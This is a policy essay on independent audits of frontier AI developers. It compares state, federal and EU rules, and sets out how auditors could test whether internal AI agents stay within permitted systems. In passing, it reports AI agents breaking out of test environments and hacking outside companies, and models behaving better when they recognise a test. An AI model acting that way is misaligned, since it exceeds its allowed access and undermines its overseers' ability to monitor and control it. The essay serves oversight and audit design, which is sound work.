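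In his written statement for the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) did not mention audits of AI developers. He mentioned AI safety once, arguing that open models can help researchers examine and improve it. This is a different kind of outside scrutiny from an audit, and it is valuable because anybody can test a model whose weights are public. But the weights don't show how the developer ran its experiments or whether its alarms worked.

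Most of the remedies he listed for Nvidia's own compliance problems were internal, including a chief compliance officer, a new board committee on national security and export controls, and a security chief who reports directly to him. He also promised to share information with the government. He did not propose an outside auditor, although the subject was whether the public could rely on a company's account of its own controls.

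### Pacing, competition law and extinction

Huang's remarks on pacing changed somewhat within a week. At the summit he said that a laboratory could voluntarily pause or pace itself if it felt it was out of control. He then said that AI companies should go "as fast as we can" but never ship products before they are ready (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) describes this as a hardening of his position and the opposite of what the pacing proposals ask for.

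Huang's two statements can be reconciled. A company could go as fast as possible by default and stop on its own when it loses control, though it would first have to notice that it had lost control. In both statements Huang leaves the decision to the individual company, so neither supports a common pace for the industry.

AI developers would probably need some exemption from competition law to agree on a common pace. Huang finds this baffling, and told Klein he had not heard before of a company wanting exemptions from antitrust and product liability law before it could control its own pace, according to 董. (Amodei's difficulty was with antitrust law, and it is less clear whom Huang had in mind on product liability.) By late September the laboratories were facing an antitrust lawsuit over their plans to slow down, Tom's Hardware reported. Without an exemption, each can slow down with legal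 safety only by itself, which Amodei thinks would achieve little.

The sharpest disagreement is over extinction. Infobae reported that one of Anthropic's safety leaders had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Huang called such figures "made up" and told CBS News that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage and called the alarm over AI a hoax. According to Dina, Huang did not adopt the word, but 龙 reported that he praised the president after the call for seeing through the hoax.

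In support, Huang listed expert predictions that he said had failed: that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would write 90% of code within a year, and that half of entry-level jobs would soon disappear. Radiologists are still in demand, but the forecast about code looks early rather than wrong, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Failed forecasts about jobs are also weak evidence about whether a very capable system could escape control. Huang is right that nobody can derive the 10% estimate from data, but the same applies to an estimate of zero.

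His case for auditors does not depend on the answer, which is one of its attractions. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense can still want an outsider to check that a company's agents stay where it puts them. People would disagree again when deciding what auditors should look for. An auditor worried about defective products would concentrate on what a company sells, while one worried about an AI takeover would spend more time on the models it uses internally.

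### Klein's challenge

Klein doubted that the labs could be trusted to police themselves. He pointed to the employees' letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures, and to its claim that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. If so, telling a lab not to ship an unready product may do little good, because its managers already know they shouldn't and expect a rival to ship first.

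Huang rejected the premise, saying "These are companies with agency" and that he could decline to launch one of his own products if he believed it was unsafe. He did not accept that 400 million Americans were pushing the laboratories to release untested products. But the employees had blamed competition between the companies, not the public, and Huang hardly addressed that.

Huang's remarks about liability offer a better answer. If an unsafe release can ruin a company, competition gives it a reason to be careful as well as a reason to hurry, and its managers can't use a rival's behavior as an excuse. Airlines compete fiercely and still ground aircraft. But the public hears about plane crashes, and investigators examine the wreckage. When an AI company loses control of an experiment on its own premises, outsiders may never find out unless somebody with access is free to tell them. Huang has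 not made clear whether his auditors would have that freedom.

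## The case for audits required by law

Under the White House Accord, each company can mostly decide what its auditor may tell the public. Supporters of compulsory audits want the law to decide this instead. They would require every frontier developer to let in an outside auditor, who would apply standards written by the government. Illinois, the only American state that requires audits of frontier developers, makes them hire an auditor but lets them write many of the standards themselves.

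### The coalition letter

Twenty organisations and five individuals made both demands in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate on September 16, 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published and signed the letter. Other signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Daniel Kokotajlo also signed, as did Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored that state's AI safety law.

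Senators were already negotiating a bill. Two days before the letter, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The signatories asked, at a minimum, for enforceable safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

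They gave the companies some credit for their voluntary agreements but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether a company was keeping its commitments. The Hugging Face break-in that summer helped their case, and so did an incident at Anthropic. The company disclosed on July 30 that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to the *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

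The letter is short and leaves most of the design to Congress. The signatories did not say who should do the audits, who should receive the reports or what the standards should contain.

MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to work. A legal requirement puts the same burden on every competitor, so a careful company needn't fall behind a careless one. It also covers companies that would never volunteer, and it prevents a company from ending the audits when it tires of them, as Anthropic presumably could with METR.

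### Amodei's June proposal and the aviation model

In June 2026, three months before the letter, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* compulsory testing by a qualified third party for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model presented an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release or have it withdrawn. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation authorised and inspected by the government.

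*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's outline of the plan, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. To be covered, a developer would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Fines would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

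Amodei's model for mandatory audits is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft's design before an airline can carry passengers in it. The comparison helps explain why a company's word shouldn't be enough, since passengers can't inspect an aircraft and even an honest manufacturer can make a mistake that kills hundreds of people. Aviation also shows that an industry can have compulsory approval and still sell many of its products.

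The comparison with aircraft is less useful on timing, because an AI model can cause harm before it is released. An aircraft that has never left the factory threatens few people outside it, so approval before commercial service comes early enough. A power to block releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. Amodei's September plan would partly fill this gap by embedding evaluators inside the company while it is still building and testing its models.

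### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to report on each new model and to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement. The requirement was removed during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

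Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the law's main advance over those of the other two states.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent experts test a model for the most serious risks, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. These experts evaluate the model rather than audit the company. The EU does require independent audits of the largest online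 platforms under the Digital Services Act, and the law firm Cooley (2026) compared that requirement with the one in Illinois.

| Law | Outside check | How often | Who sees the result | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | – | – | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | – | – | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit of compliance with the law's safety rules, including the company's own framework | Every year from 2028 | State officials and the public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
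| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Independent tests of models, for companies that sign the Code | For each model, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office; a published summary where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state Senate's engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no notes away. The company pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish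 a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

This is much more than the Accord promises, since the Accord's auditor reports to a committee of the board. But the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own framework. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the risks of using models inside the company, so a developer can't leave out an awkward one, but it can decide how strict to be, as it can under the Accord.

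The fines are also small. A company that skipped the audit would risk $1 million the first time, which may well be less than a thorough audit would cost. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law provides no power to stop a release, whereas the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

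Under its reporting rules, Illinois might not have learned of the Hugging Face break-in. In the engrossed text, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate rule covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes behaviour during tests designed to bring out such deception, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is one of these.

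The most demanding state proposals have generally failed, while more modest ones that follow existing industry practice have passed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Companies were publishing safety frameworks before California required them to. Illinois's audit requirement is something of an exception, since few companies had hired an auditor to check whether they followed their frameworks.

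### The bills in Congress

Three federal bills would do more than check whether a company keeps its own promises. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4, 2026, when none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ over who would do the evaluating and how much they would leave to the companies.

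Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. That version has two layers of outside checks. An annual audit would assess whether a large developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate.

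In that text, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The principle is reasonable, but it is alarming as a legal rule. Suppose a verifier expected a model to bring $100 billion in benefits but gave it a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so the model would pass easily. The developer would also collect much of the benefit while other people bore most of the damage. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

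Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organisations to test the models.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the coalition asked for. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, have so far published an outline and a discussion draft. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government would write the standards and place its own evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

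The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which none of the other proposals would do. That power would give Amodei's pacing plan a legal basis and spare rival companies from needing to agree among themselves to slow down. The main drawback is that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

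Requiring tests before internal use would cover more than a licence for release, but it might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the danger came from the test itself. An evaluator would have had to examine the test environment before anyone ran the agents in it. Another bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Homeland Security Department power to shut down AI systems. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that it leaves out incidents during structured testing.

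Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each covered developer regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster, meaning over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. The grounds don't include automated research, the fourth risk in Amodei's June essay. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one.

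The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, took this as a sign that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns but better on auditors' access to information, and he liked that it would employ auditors continuously. He also saw a reasonable case for weaker government powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger ones.

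Anthropic has grounds for that fear. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against a vendetta. Requiring that the danger also be imminent is harder to justify, because a model may be impossible to suspend once its weights have leaked or its agents have spread.

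All three bills face a president who prefers self-policing. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If Trump vetoed a bill and everyone voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Maloy is the only Republican now backing any of the bills.

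### Whether a federal law should override state laws

Much of the technology industry wants one set of national AI rules in place of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through taxes on the growth it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

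The objection that state laws conflict is weaker for audits of frontier developers than for AI tools sold in fifty states, where conflict may well be a problem. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions and requirements, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard that it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only Illinois requires an audit, so a developer would currently need only one. The industry could fairly answer that other states may soon require their own audits, with different criteria and deadlines.

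The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This could have blocked the Illinois audits before they began. Trahan's November revision would instead set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand. The SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws in the same areas, although the company argued in June that Congress shouldn't do so without a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. thezvi and others doubt that the draft is strong enough to justify overriding those laws.

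If federal law sets a floor, someone must decide which state laws exceed it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observed. If federal law required one audit a year by a licensed verifier and a state required two by any competent firm, courts might have to decide whether the state law was more protective. The engrossed Illinois text would avoid some of this duplication. Once the state designates a federal law with audits and incident reporting at least equivalent to its own, a developer may meet the Illinois requirements by complying with that law.

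### Fixing the standards too early

Amodei used to share this objection. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous, but not exactly how, or how to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, and by the time a technology's effects are clear, they may be hard to control. So Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their practices, hoping the disclosures would inform better laws later.

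He answers that the risks have now arrived. Models have found serious flaws in every major operating system, and agents have escaped from tests. This is a good reason to stop waiting, but it leaves open how to keep the tests up to date. A test written into law this year could be useless by 2028, and a company could train its models to pass it.

A law can set the goal and leave the methods to people who can change them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one testing method in law. The drawback is that two verifiers with different methods could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and one of them might be cheaper. Fathom also wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

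Alternatively, a regulator could write detailed standards and revise them every year. This fits the coalition's demand better, but it depends on the regulator having the will and the staff to do it. If Congress passed such a law soon, the Trump administration would write the first standards, and they would probably not be strict. CAISI's budget is $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, which supports compulsory vetting. That is 1.5% of what a company must spend on AI research to meet one of Anthropic's proposed thresholds.

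The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An agency short of money and staff would miss many deadlines, so models could be released without evaluation. The institute also doubts the need to build a private industry of assessors from nothing when there are only about five frontier laboratories, because a government team could be faster and more independent.

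### The cost to smaller companies

Audit costs don't shrink much with the size of the company. Even a small company has to collect the records, answer the auditor's questions and pay the auditor's fee. If the total were $5 million, it would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10% for one earning $50 million. Large companies may welcome a rule that hurts their smaller competitors more. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill while trade groups warned about its effects on liability, standards and open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

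Thresholds would largely keep audit requirements from burdening small companies. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI isn't small. Its ongoing assessments by a licensed verifier would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which covers roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model wouldn't need an audit.

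But revenue is only a rough guide to danger. A developer with rich investors and no customers could train a very capable model and remain below Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. Nvidia's chip sales put it far above that threshold, so the Illinois audit would apply to Nvidia as soon as it trained a large enough model, however small its model business was.

Thresholds of computing power also go out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator must consider such advances when it reviews the thresholds, but it can only raise them. It would also need the power to lower them.

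A threshold based on capability, which Brundage and colleagues prefer, tracks danger more closely than one based on computing power, but someone must test a model before knowing whether the law covers it. The EU combines the two methods. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is covered, and the Commission can add others based on their capabilities. This seems better than using either measure alone, because companies get clear warning from the computing threshold and the Commission can still catch a small but dangerous model.

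### Open-weight models

A law that controls releases works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can fix it or switch it off if an auditor finds a serious fault. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards and pass it on, so there is no single release to control and no obvious company to audit afterwards. Amodei's proposal to have dangerous releases "reversed" can't work for such a model.

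The first publication of a model's weights is still a single event, though, and nobody can undo it, so there is more reason to check the model beforehand. The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. In the Illinois text, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. An auditor could also examine how the developer contains its experiments and protects unfinished models, practices that have little to do with whether it later releases the weights.

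An auditor can't vouch for altered copies of an open-weight model. The auditor could try to strip out the safeguards and report how long it took, but if it took only an afternoon, the government would have to decide whether to allow publication at all. A strict standard might amount to a ban on publishing the most capable open-weight models, which would hurt the researchers and small companies that depend on them. It would also do little to constrain foreign developers, whose weights Americans could download without any American auditor having seen the model.

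## What an audit would check

An audit, whether voluntary or required by law, needs a defined scope, which could be a model, a product built on that model, or the whole company. Huang's rule against shipping unready products implies auditing the product. The EU's Code of Practice mainly has outside experts test models. Amodei wants evaluators to see how a company trains its models and uses them internally, which is close to auditing the whole company.

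Signatories of the White House Accord agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as The Western Journal quoted it. Business Standard called this crucial because developers now connect models to software tools and other computers, rather than only using them to produce text or images. How much of this promise an audit could check depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who tested only the model could find out whether it tends to break into other systems when it can, while an auditor of the product could find out whether the version on sale does so. Neither would examine the computers on which the company tests unreleased models, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

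### A model, a product or the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about the system it covered and still mislead people about the company's risks. This can happen if auditors examine only the best-behaved system. Developers run many models at once, including research prototypes, early versions for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than anything on sale. Readers of a favourable report on the main chatbot may learn little about the riskiest of these. The company may also make a system more dangerous after the audit by giving the same model a new tool or relaxing a filter.

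Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might still do harm as part of an agent that works for hours and uses dozens of tools. A company can also protect its public service well but its research computers badly. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers. Anyone who steals a model can run it without the safeguards built around the product.

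To avoid these mistakes, the lead auditor would look at the company's computing hardware and governance (who makes decisions, on what information and under what pressures) as well as its models and software. Hardware is useful evidence because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time. If a company's records accounted for only 80% of the computing power it had used, the auditor would want to know where the rest went. The company might keep poor records, or it might have trained a model it hadn't mentioned.

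Nobody can examine everything in a large company, and a report that tries to cover everything may be too vague to act on. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit may concentrate on one part, as long as its conclusions explain how that part fits into the whole. The best scope also depends on the question. Tests of a model can show a lot about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less about whether a company can contain its AI agents, because that depends on the company's networks, alarms and staff.

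### Four categories of risk

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four categories of risk. Misuse is when people use a model to do harm, such as committing fraud or attacking a computer network. Unintended behaviour is when a model does something neither its developer nor its user wanted, whether through incompetence, such as deleting important files, or through misalignment. Information security covers the risk that someone steals or tampers with models, research or users' data. The last category, which they call emergent social phenomena, covers harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement to self-harm.

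They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did little harm, such as invented citations in a textbook, and those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars. They left out broader changes, including job losses and the decline of skills that people no longer practise, because these are hard to trace to one company's conduct.

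Existing rules cover the list unevenly. By their assessment, the laws in California and New York fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit social harms. The EU's Code of Practice fully covers everything except social harms, which it covers in part. The Accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and unintended access, but no social harms. This is a notable gap, because a wave of lawsuits over chatbots has added to the demand for independent oversight, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

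The category determines what the auditor looks for. An agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative falls under unintended behaviour. If a customer had told it to, the same break-in would be misuse, and the auditor would ask how well the developer screens customers' requests. The Hugging Face incident also raised information security questions because the agents exposed some of OpenAI's data.

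### Turning the Accord's promise into a testable claim

No auditor could test the Accord's promise as it stands, because it does not say whose intentions count or how to establish them. In December the White House restated it as a promise that models would not access systems in "unexpected ways", according to CNA. The new wording is arguably worse, because a company that expected its agents to get out occasionally could say that nothing unexpected had happened. Loose wording has already weakened the EU's audits of online platforms. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) cites critiques of those audits, which found that formal reports can be weak when the criteria and tests are not properly specified.

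A company and its auditor could instead agree on a claim like this:

> Between January 1 and March 31, 2027, no AI agent that the company ran for testing, research or its own operations connected to a computer system that was not on the written list for its task. If an agent had tried, an alarm would have reached a staff member within an hour, and that person could have stopped the agent.

This version has dates, covers internal use and replaces intentions with a written list. Without the second sentence, a company with no working alarm might pass simply because no agent tried to leave that quarter. Agents that customers run would need a separate claim, because the customers choose the tasks.

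The company would need several controls to make the claim true:

- a list of permitted systems for each task, which someone other than the person running the task approves in advance
- network barriers that block all other connections
- passwords and access keys that open only the permitted systems
- monitoring software that records what agents do and raises an alarm
- a person on duty with the authority and the means to stop an agent
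- a procedure for recording and investigating every alarm

Most of these concern how a company monitors its internal agents and how it restricts what they can do, two areas that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends outside evaluators examine first. The paper adds the alignment of the models themselves, which affects how often an agent will try to get around these controls.

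### What each kind of evidence can show

An auditor could start by testing the model. The auditor would give an agent ordinary work in a sealed practice environment and record whether it tries to reach a system that is not on its list. If it does so several times in 100 tests, the company has a problem. If it never does, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a company that gave its agents 10,000 such tasks a month could expect about 300 attempts a month. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Even a perfect score would not show whether the barriers or the alarm work.

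Internal logs are the most direct evidence for the first half of the claim because they record what agents did in their real work, but the company produces them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an audit built on self-reported logs as "a narrative, not evidence". An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing the agents' logs with records from separate network equipment, or by asking the company to keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

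Logs can also be too long for people to read. Charnock and colleagues noted that METR and Redwood had to leave much of the analysis of the Hugging Face incident to AI agents that were often unreliable. A second agent's check may add little if both agents run on the same model. *Who Audits Whom* counts their agreement as one opinion.

Training records show what data the company used and what behaviour it rewarded. An auditor might learn that the company had rewarded agents for finishing tasks without checking how they did it, which would be a reason to expect more escape attempts. Records of computing use can also reveal a model missing from the company's list. But nobody can reliably predict from training records how a model will behave. Brundage and colleagues say that tracking computing power accurately is technically difficult, so less thorough audits will probably have to trust the company's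 figures.

Auditors can test security controls directly. They could attempt a harmless connection from a test machine that the barriers should block, or set off a practice alarm early on a Sunday morning and time the response. These tests provide strong evidence about those machines on that day, but they can't rule out an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's agents escaped through.

The company's incident files should show what has gone wrong before, how long staff took to notice and whether they fixed the cause. Near misses are especially useful, because in aviation and nuclear power they have often been early signs of disaster. An empty file could mean that nothing happened or that nobody wrote anything down. The auditor can find out which by picking alarms from the logs and checking whether the file records them.

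Staff interviews can reveal where practice departs from policy. An engineer might mention, for example, that the night shift mutes the alarm because it goes off too often. Interviews can also raise concerns that managers may fail to hear or ignore. In internal surveys at Boeing before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, 39% of the employees who certified parts on behalf of the aviation regulator reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns, according to Brundage and colleagues. Because people forget things and protect themselves and their friends, an auditor should speak to several people privately and check what they say against the records.

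Board papers show what the company's leaders knew and what they did about it. If the security team asked for money to repair a broken alarm and the board refused, the minutes might record that. But the minutes can't show whether the alarm works, and people who expect outsiders to read them may write them cautiously.

### Findings that support, qualify or refute the claim

An auditor would combine these sources, since each makes up for some weakness in the others. For the claim about agents, the findings might look like this:

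| Evidence | Supports the claim | Qualifies it | Refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network records | Every connection was to a system on the task's list | One group of machines has no records for a week | An agent connected to another company's server that was not on its list |
| Lists of permitted systems | A second person approved every list in advance | Some lists are so broad that they permit almost anything | Staff added systems to a list after an agent had reached them |
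| Practice alarms | Staff could stop the agent within an hour in all 20 drills | They managed it only during working hours | Several drills set off no alarm |
| Incident files | Every alarm in the logs has an entry and an explanation | Some entries give no cause | An entry describes an unauthorised connection |

A single unauthorised connection would disprove the first half of the claim, even if it did no harm. The alarm might still have worked, so the auditor should report on each half separately and say how serious any failure was.

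The auditor should also state how much of the evidence the team examined. Suppose an agent got out on one of the quarter's 90 days, and the auditor read the network records for 30 days chosen at random. The auditor would have a two-in-three chance of missing the escape. In that case, the auditor could honestly report only that the team found no unauthorised connections on the days it examined, which is a much weaker claim than that there were none. To check whether there were any during the quarter, it would be better to search all the records automatically and then check a sample by hand.

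A company might also refuse to hand over some of the records. If it had no good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do. Otherwise a company could get a better report by withholding the worst evidence.

### How much access evaluators need

The EU's Code of Practice says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access to a model but doesn't spell out what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

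1. Evaluators can question the model and read its answers and written reasoning, but can't look inside it. They also receive versions without the usual refusals, basic facts about training and safeguards, and at least 20 working days.
2. Evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see how likely it thought each possible next word was. The company explains in detail how it ran its own tests.
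3. Evaluators can also examine the model's internal calculations, full reports of the company's tests and a breakdown of the training data. They have more than 20 working days.

The paper matches these levels to three phrases in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is its authors' interpretation, and the Code leaves room for others. They think companies could already provide the second level, but evaluators have often had less than the first. Two outside organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week or less. In January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried the third level on a model whose weights were secret, although Goodfire's planned study of OpenAI's models appears to come close. (These are not the AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit's conclusion.)

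Even the third level would leave out much of what an auditor needs to check the claim about agents, because the paper is about testing models for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator could study every number inside a model and still not know whether anyone responds to the alarm. The Hugging Face investigation had the reverse problem. The researchers had logs of what the agents had done but could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues pointed out, so they couldn't test how readily it would do the same again.

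Goyal and colleagues simulated audits to test how much access to a model helps an auditor. They varied how far inside the model the auditor could see, how many questions the auditor could ask, and how large a neural network the auditor could use to analyse the answers. In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a small model treated two groups. In another, the auditor had to notice when a developer passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. In the third, the auditor had to tell when a large language model was lying.

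Asking more questions and using a larger analysing network helped most with measuring unequal treatment. Seeing inside the model was decisive for catching the developer's deception. Access to one internal layer was crucial for detecting lies, but further layers added little, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on. The models in the first two tasks were tiny compared with frontier models, and the researchers could train their simulated auditors on examples with known answers, which real auditors often lack.

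These results suggest that a company could sometimes offer more data or computing power in place of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues doubt such exchanges, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from the outside, however much information evaluators have. The experiments partly support their doubt, since substitution seems to work for measuring an honest company's model but much less well for catching a company that cheats.

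### Protecting secrets

With deeper access, more people could leak trade secrets or the weak points of a company's safeguards. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally carry ideas from one to another.

Other industries have ways to limit the risk of sharing confidential information. Before a merger, for example, a small team may study the other company's confidential files in a closed room or on an isolated computer system, then stay out of decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. An AI company could have auditors work in its offices, on its computers, with accounts that expire and a record of every file they open. It could also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything, and make auditors legally liable for leaks.

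An auditor can check the claim about agents using relatively few of a developer's most valuable secrets. The auditor must see network records, lists of permitted systems and responses to alarms, but can do most of the work without knowing how the company designed the model. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic normally withholds the design of its models. That would hinder this audit less than a study of whether a model conceals its aims.

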